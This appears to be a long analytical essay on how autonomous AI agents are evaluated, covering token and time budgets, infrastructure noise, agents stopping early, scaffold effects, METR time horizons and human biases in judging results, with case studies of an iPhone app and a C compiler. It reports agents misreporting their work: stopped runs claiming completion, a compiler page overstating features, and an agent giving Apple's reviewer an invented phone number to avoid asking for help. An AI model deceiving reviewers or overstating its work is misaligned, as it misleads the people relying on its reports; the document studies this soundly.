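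AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. The later Mythos version also completed a second exercise, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. The Decoder reports that no model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator with a cap of 10 million would therefore have recorded no completions and could have distinguished the models only by their step counts. Ten attempts are too few to rank the models that finished, since the exact 95% interval is 26% to 88% for six successes and 7% to 65% for three.

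AISI caps models at 2.5 million tokens per task when it estimates time horizons on shorter cyber tasks, to keep results comparable over the years. Without the cap, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. But the cap also makes progress look slower, because newer models gain more from large budgets. The Decoder reports that raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' horizon from about two hours to 14 and cut the estimated doubling time from 67–91 days to 40–50.

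Using more tokens does not always produce better results. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest on a test of defensive security work while using roughly a tenth as many tokens as DeepSeek's models. It is also hard to choose a fair token cap for an individual task. AISI found that agents use thousands of tokens on tasks that take a person a minute, millions on tasks that take an hour, and billions on tasks that take a week. Within a narrower range of task lengths, the relationship between human time and token use is weak. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compared 500 software tasks and found that 11% of those that experts expected to take over an hour used fewer tokens than the average task expected to take under 15 minutes.

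Curves of score against budget can look very smooth when they average many tasks, but a single run is much less smooth. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) fits a curve almost perfectly to the average score on 134 tasks. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 665 runs on AutoLab, a set of 36 research-engineering tasks with limits of 2 to 12 hours. When a run improved on its best score, the average gain was 14 points out of 100. A time limit that falls just before such a jump can make a run look much worse than the average curve would suggest.

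An evaluator with only one long run can still learn how the score depends on the budget. *Beyond Success Rate* recommends applying lower budgets to the completed run. To do this, the evaluator saves a copy of the work every few hours and grades each copy. The results for lower budgets are approximate, because an agent told it had two hours might have planned differently from one told it had twenty.

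### Memory limits, time-outs and faulty servers

Computing resources can change a score even when the model, scaffold and tasks stay the same. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) tested one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. The strictest setting shut down any run that exceeded the recommendation, even for a moment, while the loosest had no limit. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher in the loosest setting than in the strictest, and infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of tasks to 0.5%.

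Preventing crashes explains only part of this gain. When Anthropic allowed three times the recommended resources, errors fell to 2.1%, but the success rate changed no more than chance would explain. Most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Above three times the recommended resources, errors fell by another 1.6 points while the success rate rose by almost 4 points. The agents used the extra memory for approaches that had been impossible before, such as installing large software packages. So an evaluator who excuses a crash should run the task again rather than assume that the agent would have passed.

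It can also be unclear whether the evaluator or the agent caused a crash. In one statistics task, some models began by installing the usual Python packages for data science and used up a tight memory allowance before writing any of the solution. Other models wrote the mathematics from scratch, which needs much less memory. The evaluator set the limit, but the agent chose the approach that exceeded it. This is a planning mistake if the agent knew about the limit, but if it didn't, the test rewards models that happen to write programs that need little memory.

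The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.5 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their setups. It adds that time limits matter in some configurations but gives no figures for them.

Terminal-Bench's maintainers have since used Anthropic's method to set the resources for version 4.0. They gave every task a limit of eight hours, which the best models rarely reach. Most of the remaining errors are refusals and answers that exceed the model's output limit. Faults in the tasks can affect scores even more than resources do. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Fixing them raised agents' scores by up to 12 points, though the ranking of 19 agents hardly changed. Unequal resources threaten rankings more,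 because they can favour one agent over another.

### Agents that stop before time runs out

Many long runs end before the time limit. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten hours and one H100, a powerful AI chip, to train a small language model to do better on a particular test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex typically stopped within two or three hours. The researchers also tried a 20-hour limit, but dropped that experiment because agents often stopped well before the tenth hour.

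The PostTrainBench leaderboard now lists GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 twice each. PostTrainBench explains that in the entries marked "Reprompted", a person told the agent to continue each time it stopped before the ten hours were up. Both entries for each model had the same time limit, but only the one without reprompting shows what the agent does without human help.

The argument for accepting the agent's decision to stop is that knowing when work is finished is part of the job. Someone who leaves an agent running overnight wants to find finished work in the morning. Agents are often wrong about when they are finished. On AutoLab, 66% of runs ended because the agent stopped, and in 87% of those cases its last message claimed that the work was complete. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), where agents handle cases on behalf of patients, 71% of the incomplete runs ended because the agent declared itself finished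 with required work still open, and only about a fifth reached the limit on actions. A larger budget would not have helped the agents that stopped early, and an employee who handed in the same work would get no credit for what they might have done with the remaining time.

One argument for letting a person tell a stopped agent to "continue" is that this takes no skill, and almost any user would do it. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run of Qwen3.7-Max that ended after about 65 seconds. The agent wrote a hypothesis, announced that it was stopping, and added "Ready for your next instruction." It had run no experiments, so it scored zero. The run shows that the agent did not continue without prompting, but gives almost no evidence about whether it could have done the research.

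Zheng and colleagues provide evidence that agents stop when they could still improve their scores. They compared runs that ended early with runs of the same model on the same task that had a similar score at that point but continued. By the deadline, the runs that continued had gained 4.8 points on AutoLab and 7.2 on FrontierSWE, a set of software tasks with a 20-hour limit. The agents tended to stop just after submitting work, whatever its score.

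Stopping early can also reverse a ranking. The two models that stopped earliest on AutoLab came last when the researchers divided their gains by the time allowed, but first and second when they divided them by the time actually worked. If many agents quit, the average score levels off even while the others keep improving. Early endings accounted for 28% of the flattening in AutoLab's curve. An evaluator who sees a plateau has to check how many runs were still going before concluding that more time doesn't help.

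A prompt to continue gives the agent some information, because it implies that someone thinks the work could be better. McFadyen and colleagues tested a similar prompt. After each submission, they told the agent only that they had saved its answer, and invited it to improve the answer or try a different approach. Counting the best submission instead of the first raised scores by 5 to 13 points, depending on the benchmark. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain rose from 9 points to 25 when they also told the agent whether each answer was right, as an evaluator does by writing "that's still wrong, try again".

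Continuing can also make the work worse. On HealthBench, agents often reached a good answer and then submitted a worse one. Zheng and colleagues found that grading a run's last submission instead of its best one lowered the score by about 8 points. To compare prompted and unprompted runs fairly, evaluators have to state which version of the work they graded and who or what picked it.

Restarting is a different kind of help. Zheng and colleagues used recorded runs to simulate a rule that starts a new attempt whenever the agent quits and keeps the best score. The rule added 4.4 points on AutoLab and 3.5 on FrontierSWE without extending the time limit. But the agent gets several tries, so the result is closer to pass@k than to the success rate of one run.

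### Which failures to excuse

Evaluators disagree about how to handle crashes. *PAST-Bench* (2026) gives a run that crashes or times out a score of zero and allows no second attempt. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) classifies how each run ended using a fixed list of causes. If the agent stops using its tools, repeats itself until the software halts it, or reaches a limit, the benchmark grades the work as it stands. If the server or the evaluation software fails, the evaluator reruns the task once and keeps both records.

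The strict rule is easier to defend when the whole system is under test. *PAST-Bench* compares scaffolds that all use the same model. Some retry a failed request to the model up to three times, while another adds no retries. A customer would benefit from the retries, so it is reasonable for the scaffold without them to lose points when a request fails. In a study of the model alone, those lost points would be noise because they reflect a difference between scaffolds.

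Scoring every time-out as a failure can also miss successful runs. In *DeployBench* (2026), where agents have to get research software running, 13 of the 65 runs that hit the time limit passed the final check because the agents had already done the work but hadn't stopped. GPT-5.3-Codex had seven of these passes in its 16 timed-out runs.

Refusals are harder to classify, because the developer may have intended them. Counting them as failures, as *FrontierCS 2* does, suits a test of usefulness. In a test of dangerous abilities, the same rule could make a capable model look harmless, when someone who got around the refusal would get far more from it than the test suggested. Terminal-Bench dropped two tasks from version 4.0 because of refusals, which makes it a cleaner measure of ability but hides a problem that users would meet.

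Evaluators can often change output limits, though failures caused by these limits may look like refusals in a table of errors. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes exceeded its output limit on Terminal-Bench 4.0. The maintainers say they had not turned on a setting that allows longer answers and might have helped, so readers can discount those failures if they wish.

Websites use CAPTCHAs to block automated programs. An agent's failure to get past one counts if the question is whether spammers could run the agent unattended, but it is incidental if the question is whether the agent can build an app, because solving the puzzle contributes nothing to the app. The same reasoning applies to more substantial help, such as the five interventions in the iPhone app run or the 24-hour extension in the shadow evaluations of July 2026, but the more a person does, the less of the result can be credited to the agent.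 A useful test is whether the help required knowledge of the task. Solving a CAPTCHA or restarting a crashed process doesn't, but pointing out which file contains the mistake does.

### ARC-AGI-3 under two scaffolds

Limits built into the scaffold can matter more than any of these. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions, all of which people can solve. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the same model in two scaffolds. In the standard scaffold, which is the same for every developer's models, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The other scaffold uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to condense long conversations. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% in the standard scaffold and 99.9% in the one with OpenAI's features.

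The higher-scoring run cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. In the standard scaffold, the score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the setting for reasoning effort. In the other, which kept the model's memory intact, the score was at least 96.7% at every setting. Someone who saw only the standard results might reasonably have concluded that the games were still hard for the model and that it needed a lot of reasoning to play them.

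ARC Prize publishes both scores because it thinks they measure different things. The standard scaffold gives every model the same minimal interface, which the organisation believes should be enough for a truly general AI. The other scaffold shows how well the model works with the tools its developer built for it. Both are fair tests, but a customer would normally use the developer's tools, so the 99.9% is the better guide to what the model can do in practice. ARC Prize also tried a third scaffold in which the model could write and run its own programs. It warns against comparing that result with human scores, because the people who played the games had no such tools.

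As in the coding tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, the choice of scaffold affects some models more than others. On PostTrainBench, Rank and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's Codex but only 7.7% in OpenCode, a scaffold that works with many developers' models. The small models scored 7.5% before any training, so the agent barely improved them in OpenCode. Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 17% in both its developer's scaffold and OpenCode. The OpenCode results come from one run per combination of small model and test, but a 12-point gap across 28 combinations is unlikely to be due to chance.

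### What each treatment lets an evaluator claim

| Treatment | Claim it supports | Question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Count unfinished work as a failure | How often the agent succeeds within this limit | Whether it would have succeeded with more time |
| Raise the limit until scores level off | Roughly the best this agent can do in this setup | What users with smaller budgets will get |
| Accept the agent's decision to stop | How it performs unattended | What it could do if someone told it to continue |
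| Prompt it to continue | What it can do with minimal supervision | Whether it would finish alone |
| Count crashes and refusals as failures | How often a customer gets finished work | How able the underlying model is |
| Rerun after server faults | How it performs on working equipment | How reliable the whole service is |
| Let a person solve CAPTCHAs | Whether it can do the rest of the task | Whether it can do the whole task alone |
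| Use one scaffold for every model | How the models compare in that scaffold | How they compare in their developers' own scaffolds |

These claims hold only if the evaluator chooses the treatment before seeing the result and applies it to every agent. Suppose an agent succeeds 40% of the time, and its evaluator wrongly blames a third of its failures on the server and reruns each of those once. Its reported success rate rises to 48% (0.4 + 0.6 × ⅓ × 0.4), while an equally good agent that gets no reruns stays at 40%. *AGIBenchmark* guards against this by fixing the list of excusable causes in advance. It also keeps the records of both attempts, so a reader who disagrees with an excuse can count the first attempt as a failure.

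## How task difficulty is measured and how people read successes and failures

People who hear that an agent finished a task usually want to know how hard it was. The answer depends on how difficulty is measured. Most measures describe how hard the work is for people, which can be a poor guide to how often agents fail at it.

### Four ways to call a task hard

The most popular measure of task difficulty is the time a skilled person needs. It is easy to understand and, as Ord notes, lets very different kinds of work be compared. But long work isn't necessarily hard. METR points out that a thousand separate one-hour maths problems are not a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. METR looks for long tasks that can't be split up this way, such as debugging a system in which each repair exposes a new fault.

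The share of people who succeed at a task is a different measure of difficulty from the time it takes. Most people may fail to solve a riddle that takes a minute, but almost anyone can copy out a long document, even though it takes all day. Evaluators can also count how many earlier agents succeeded. If none did, the task may be hard, or it may be impossible, like some of the faulty tasks in the original CORE-Bench.

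Expert opinion is cheaper than the other two measures of difficulty. It is often the only measure available for a single large project, because few evaluators will pay several engineers to do the same month of work just for a comparison. It is also the easiest measure to revise once the result is known.

Finally, a task can be hard because the instructions are vague or because nobody can easily check the answer. Suppose the firm with two customer lists wants to merge them and also to decide which customers to stop serving. Each job might take an employee an hour, so they would be equally hard if measured by human time. But a programmer can test the merged list, while the second job is much harder to check because it requires knowledge of the business and no test will show that the decision was right.

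### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's time horizon uses human working time to measure what agents can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method.

METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or the times of people who were checking the task for faults.

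METR then runs an agent on all the tasks and fits a logistic curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the length of the task, h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. To find the length at which the agent succeeds with some other probability p, METR (2026) rearranges the formula:

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

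For p = 50%, this is h. For p = 80%, it is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which can be much shorter. The LessWrong user tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's original figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, which imply a β of about 0.8. The same curve gives about nine minutes at 90% and half a minute at 99%. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the results.

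One person can call GPT-5 a two-hour agent and another can call it a 25-minute agent based on the same runs. Both figures describe how difficult the work is, not how long the agent spends on it. When the agent succeeds, it is typically several times faster than a person.

At its 50% horizon, an agent may succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. METR found that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If an evaluator gives such an agent one run on one of these tasks, the result therefore depends more on which task the evaluator picked than on chance variation between runs.

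### How far the horizon depends on the tasks

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a larger set of tasks. The table shows five of those models.

| Model | 50% horizon, old set (170 tasks) | 50% horizon, new set (228 tasks) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
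| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

The models had not changed, and METR attributes the differences in their results mainly to the new tasks and random variation between runs, and to a small extent to new evaluation software. Older models' results tended to fall and newer models' results to rise, which made progress look faster and cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and acknowledges that it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

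The estimates are weakest at the top of the range. The new set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them. Opus 4.5's 95% confidence interval ran from just under 3 hours to about 12. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, with an interval from 5.3 to 66. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the specific number literally. METR's May 2026 warning about horizons above 16 hours applies to this set of tasks.

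METR has since added much longer tasks and published its latest results on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal does not say which success threshold the week refers to, which matters because GPT-5's two horizons differed by a factor of more than five. Most of the human times in the new set are again estimates.

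Errors in human completion times affect individual time horizons more than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical spread between people would change a horizon by a factor of 2.3, so a ten-hour horizon could really be about four hours or 23 hours.

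The human times have two known biases, which work in opposite directions. METR averages only successful attempts, so a task that most people fail can look short if the few who succeed are quick. Accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. But METR thinks its times are probably too long to represent an expert's normal work, because the people it hires have never seen the project before. A two-hour task is therefore closer to two hours of work for a new employee or a freelancer.

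Estimates of task difficulty also depend on the choice of curve. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for an agent rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs, so that going from 3 minutes to 30 adds as much difficulty as going from 30 minutes to five hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and fitted a flexible curve to the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks. They found that difficulty for the models hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbed steadily. Replacing a five-minute task with a 25-minute one may therefore make an evaluation only slightly harder.

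Until March 2026, METR mistakenly fitted a penalised version of the regression, and correcting this cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. That change is small compared with the confidence intervals, but larger than many of the differences between models that people argue about.

### Work that people find easy and agents find hard

The time a task takes people is an imperfect measure of its difficulty for agents, because agents and people struggle with different things. Ord notes that some tasks in spatial reasoning and intuitive physics are quick for people but hard for AI, while AI can quickly do other tasks that would take people an extremely long time.

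The best current models still perform unevenly across tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. On OSWorld 2.0, where the model has to operate a computer through its screen, it scored 72.6%. Most people would expect it to fail more often at the mathematics, since most office workers can use a computer but almost none could solve those problems. However, the two percentages are not on a common scale, and the OSWorld tasks are not trivial, since Astra spends about 40 minutes on each.

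The scaffold can cause some of this unevenness. GPT-6 Astra appeared weak at the ARC-AGI-3 games, which people find manageable, but this weakness disappeared in a scaffold that preserved its memory.

Models also have different strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* takes Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, and splits it by subject. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 overall by 166 to 164 but trails it on software engineering by 164 to 167. Two evaluators could therefore reach opposite conclusions about which model is better, each correct for their own task, if one tested a single programming project and the other a single mathematical problem.

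Whether anyone can check a task's answer probably affects its difficulty more for agents than for people. Ord observes that METR's original tasks all allowed automatic scoring, which also makes tasks well suited to training. An agent may therefore have had much more practice at work that looks hard to people than at work that looks ordinary.

METR's recent results fit this explanation. Faisal describes a new task in which models had to design AI evaluations that METR could use in its own research. METR's staff judged none of the designs good enough to use, though they rated Claude Opus 5.5's "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, every model had been "clearly below the bar". Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There are only a few such tasks, so they are a weak basis for predicting how fast models will improve.

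Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two models at the top of its index.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates the gap between METR's chart and performance on real tasks. Data from inside OpenAI and Google suggest that, at 80% success, OpenAI's models can handle real tasks that take people about 16 minutes, and Google's can handle tasks that take about nine minutes. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart for the same models are roughly nine hours and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long. Naam concludes that the famous charts badly mislead people about current AI.

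The comparison shows that a horizon from clean, checkable tasks doesn't carry over to everyday work at an AI company. In its documentation, METR likewise expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, and warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs. But the ratios of 33 and 41 are much less reliable. The longer horizons are Naam's extrapolations from Epoch AI's index, not measurements by METR, and some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible, which would give even a perfect agent a short horizon.

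Many readers skip these qualifications. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* says that posts sharing the graph often imply or state that models may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

### What people conclude from a right or wrong answer

When a person succeeds at a hard task, it is fairly safe to assume they can do easier ones of the same kind. Someone who can solve a differential equation, for example, can almost certainly add fractions. Two groups of economists and computer scientists have studied what happens when people reason about AI in the same way.

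*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) draws on about 19,000 examples of people's generalisations across 79 tasks from two sets of questions, MMLU and BIG-Bench. Participants saw a question that a language model or a person had got right or wrong, and judged whether the same model or person would get another question right. Their judgements were consistent enough for software to predict them. MIT's news office reported that people changed their minds about a model more after a wrong answer than after a right one.

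The researchers then asked how well models would do on the questions people would choose to give them. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones, because a good answer to one question made people trust the model with others that it got wrong. A model that looks weak causes less harm in this setting because people don't rely on it.

*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) tested whether people project human difficulty onto AI, expecting it to find the same tasks easy or hard as people do. Those who do this will conclude too much when an AI fails at something people find easy or succeeds at something people find hard. Laboratory experiments gave strong evidence of this projection, which distorted participants' expectations in the predicted direction. In a field experiment with an AI that gives parenting advice, users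 lost more trust and used the service less when its unhelpful answers were less like what a person might have said. Both kinds of unhelpful answer were equally uninformative about the AI's quality.

Readers who interpret an AI agent's failure using human failure rates can become far too confident that the agent is weak. Suppose, as an invented example, that weak programmers fail an easy exercise 20% of the time and strong ones 1% of the time. If a programmer is equally likely to be weak or strong, a failure makes it 95% likely that they are weak. Now suppose weak agents fail the same exercise 30% of the time and strong agents 20%, because it involves something that all agents are bad at. If an agent is also equally likely to be weak or strong, a failure makes it only 60% likely that the agent is weak.

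The same reasoning applies to how much people can learn from a surprising run. In the logistic model of ability and difficulty, success on a hard task is strong evidence of ability, but "hard" means hard for agents, and readers mostly know how hard the task would be for themselves.

Both studies used short questions or single pieces of advice, and models from 2024 or earlier. A long case report gives readers much more information than one right or wrong answer, and this could correct the bias or give them more to misread. The experiments make it plausible that these readers share the bias, but did not measure it in them.

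### Outcome bias and the wording of results

People also judge a decision differently when they know its outcome. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave undergraduates descriptions of medical decisions and gambles in five studies. In one case, a physician decided to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and was likely to lengthen his life, but 8% of patients died from it. In some descriptions the operation succeeded, and in others the patient died.

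Participants rated the thinking behind a decision more highly when the decision turned out well. They already knew everything the decision-maker had known, so they learned nothing more from the outcome about whether the choice was sensible. Those the researchers asked said that outcomes should not affect such ratings, but outcomes still affected their own.

Agents make similar gambles. Two agents might skip a slow test to save time, and only one agent's work might contain a fault that the test would have caught. Someone who knows the results could call that agent careless and the other efficient. Hiding the result from the people who assess an agent's decisions would reduce this bias. The result is still evidence of whether the agent can do the task, and it can even be evidence about a decision if the agent knew something the assessor doesn't.

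Wording can change people's judgements even when the facts stay the same. McNeil, Pauker, Sox and Tversky (1982), in *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies*, asked people to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Surgery had better long-term results, but some patients died during or soon after it. Some people read that 90 of 100 surgical patients lived through this period and 34 were alive after five years. Others read that 10 died during it and 66 had died within five years. Of the 247 people who read about survival, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% of the 336 who read about deaths. Experienced physicians were as susceptible to the wording as patients.

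A writer can describe the same long agent run as "The agent completed nine of ten stages" or "the agent failed to finish the project." No published experiment appears to have tested how such wording affects readers of agent evaluations, so the size of the effect is unknown. Researchers could easily measure it by giving two groups of readers the same account under different headlines and asking each group what the agent could do next.

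The effect might be smaller than in the medical study, because "failed" also suggests that the writer expected the agent to finish, or that finishing was the agreed standard. The word is misleading when nobody had agreed on a standard, as with the C compiler, because readers infer one from it.

### Calling a task easy after an agent succeeds

Critics have long tended to respond to an agent's success by saying that the task was never very hard. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might sometimes prefer to talk about poetry. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly by searching enormous numbers of positions, and it could only play chess.

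It was reasonable to revise the view of chess after Deep Blue's success, because the assumption that only a general intelligence could play so well had turned out to be wrong. The success was still a real achievement, and chess was as hard for people as ever.

An agent's success is itself evidence that the task was easy, so some relabelling is justified even without a discovery like this. Suppose an agent's ability is either 0 or 2 on the logistic scale and its task's difficulty is either 0 or 4, with all four combinations equally likely. After one success, the probability that the task was the easier one rises from 50% to 91%, but the probability that the agent is the stronger one rises only to 66%. If the difficulty were already known to be 4, the same success would raise the probability that the agent is the stronger one to 87%. When critics and enthusiasts argue about a result afterwards,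 they are often disagreeing about the task's difficulty, which nobody measured beforehand.

Calling a task easier than first thought is fair when someone has learned something new about it, such as that the answer was available online, that the grader accepted a shortcut, or that people need two hours where an expert had guessed twenty. The correction then has to apply to every agent. A critic who decides that a task is easy because one agent passed it should also think less of the agents that failed it. When METR revised its tasks, it changed the human time estimates for 26 of them and recalculated the time horizons of both old and new models, which is why GPT-4's could fall while GPT-5's rose.

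It is unfair to respond to a result by keeping the same conclusion and changing only the reason for it. If someone says that no agent can write a working program of a certain kind, and then dismisses a successful one as too slow to matter, they have changed the success criterion. Speed may be the better criterion, but the original claim was still wrong. Enthusiasts can do the same when they blame a failure on vague instructions or an unrealistic task, but would have celebrated a pass under the same conditions.

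Writing down an estimate in advance makes both moves harder. In January 2026, Cotra published a median forecast that the longest 50% horizon on METR's software tasks would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, after the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, Cotra called the forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. Without the written forecast, it would have been easy to misremember the result as expected. An evaluator planning one long run can similarly ask a few specialists beforehand how long the task would take them and how likely they think the agent is to finish it.

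## Single runs reported as successes

Three long agent runs from early 2026 became well known as successes. One agent published an app in Apple's App Store, a team of agents wrote a C compiler, and a much larger team wrote a web browser. Outsiders could try all three products.

### An iPhone app in Apple's store

Kapoor and colleagues tested whether an agent could get through Apple's submission process, so they asked for only a simple app. The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running in OpenClaw, a scaffold that can use a browser and run for days. It had to write the app, sign it with Apple's security certificates, publish a privacy policy, fill in compliance forms and deal with Apple's reviewers. The main success criterion was whether the app was published. The researchers also counted interventions, and separated those that reflected the agent's limitations from those it could not have avoided.

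The agent built a breathing-exercise app and submitted it in about 45 minutes. Apple approved it ten days later. The run cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and the rest was spent on checking every five minutes whether Apple had replied. Partway through, the agent cut the cost of these checks from $35 an hour to $3 without being asked. At the original rate, ten days of checking would have cost about $8,400, and a $1,000 cap would have ended the run on the second day.

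People intervened five times. Two interventions were for logging in, because Apple blocks software from approving two-factor prompts. In the other three, the researchers gave permission to publish, restarted OpenClaw after a crash, and helped when the agent couldn't find login details they had already given it. They blamed the agent only for the last. After a team member suggested reusing the old details, the agent found a stored key that let it resume checking on the review.

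The verdict on the run depends on the criterion.

| Criterion | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Published | Success | Apple approved the app, and it went live |
| Unaided | Failure | Five interventions, one of them charged to the agent |
| Good quality | Mixed | The app worked, but its sound switch did nothing and its store screenshot had formatting errors |
| Honest with the reviewer | Failure | The agent gave Apple an invented phone number |

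The agent took the phone number from a range reserved for fiction, and the researchers noticed only when they reviewed the logs. They had told the agent that it was being evaluated and that unnecessary requests for help would count against it, which they think may have encouraged it to invent the number. Asking for a real number might have raised its count of avoidable interventions from one to two, so its dishonesty may have improved its result on this measure.

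Apple's approval is weak evidence of quality, since the reviewers let through the broken switch and the faulty screenshot. They also raised no objections, so the run did not test how the agent would handle a rejection.

### Whether the crash was the agent's failure

Kapoor and colleagues reasonably excused the crash because a spammer could easily automate a restart. The crash hardly matters if the aim is to warn Apple about what agents can nearly do. The two-factor prompts, which the researchers also excused, may be a bigger obstacle to a spammer because Apple designed them to require a person.

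The excuse is harder to defend when judging this agent. The researchers left OpenClaw mostly at its default settings so that the results would reflect what a typical user could expect, and that includes crashes. They also checked on the agent once a day to catch silent stalls, and without those checks it might have stayed stopped.

The researchers also separated the model from the scaffold inconsistently. They attributed the lost login details to the agent, calling them a memory-management problem. But remembering those details over several days depended partly on OpenClaw, as did staying switched on. If the model and scaffold are consistently treated as one agent, both failures count and the agent caused two interventions. The main result doesn't change, because the app was still published.

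### The compiler and its defects

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the same code for two weeks without internet access. Each ran in a loop that started a new session whenever the last one ended. Together they wrote a C compiler in 100,000 lines of Rust code. Carlini reports that the compiler passes 99% of most standard test suites, compiles large programs such as the database PostgreSQL, and builds a version of Linux that boots on three types of processor.

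Carlini also lists defects in the compiler. On x86 processors, code for an early stage of booting has to fit in 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so it passes that stage to GCC. The agents had only begun to write an assembler and a linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished program, so Carlini's demonstration used GCC's.

The project's public page, Anthropic's *CCC — Claude's C Compiler*, is more flattering. It lists the assembler and linker among the features and describes the compiler as needing no outside tools. The page may describe a later version, since Carlini planned to keep the agents working after the report came out. But Claude wrote all but one paragraph of the page, so it is mostly the agents' own account of their work.

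The code is public, so other people could test it. The table combines Carlini's results with those in *CCC vs GCC* (2026), Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) and a post by Regehr (2026), whose research group develops tools that test compilers with random programs.

| Criterion | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pass standard test suites | Carlini | 99% on most suites |
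| Build Linux | Carlini | Succeeded, with help from GCC on x86 |
| Build Linux | *CCC vs GCC* | All 2,844 C files compiled, but linking failed |
| Compile the example program on a new Fedora or Ubuntu system | *CCC vs GCC* | Failed |
| Compile the database SQLite | *CCC vs GCC* | Correct results, but 737 times slower than with unoptimised GCC |
| Compile random valid programs | Regehr | 14 of 101 wrong with one generator, 5 of 101 with another |
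| Reject invalid programs | Shape of Code | Missed many errors that the C standard requires compilers to report |

Within hours of the release, a user opened the project's first issue to report that the example program, which only prints a greeting, would not compile because the compiler looked for some standard files in the wrong place. The fault was small, and the agents' own tests had evidently missed it, but it would have stopped many people from using the compiler at all.

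The two Linux results don't necessarily contradict each other, since the versions or build procedures may have differed. But Linux was the headline test, and a competent outsider who followed a reasonable procedure could not reproduce the success.

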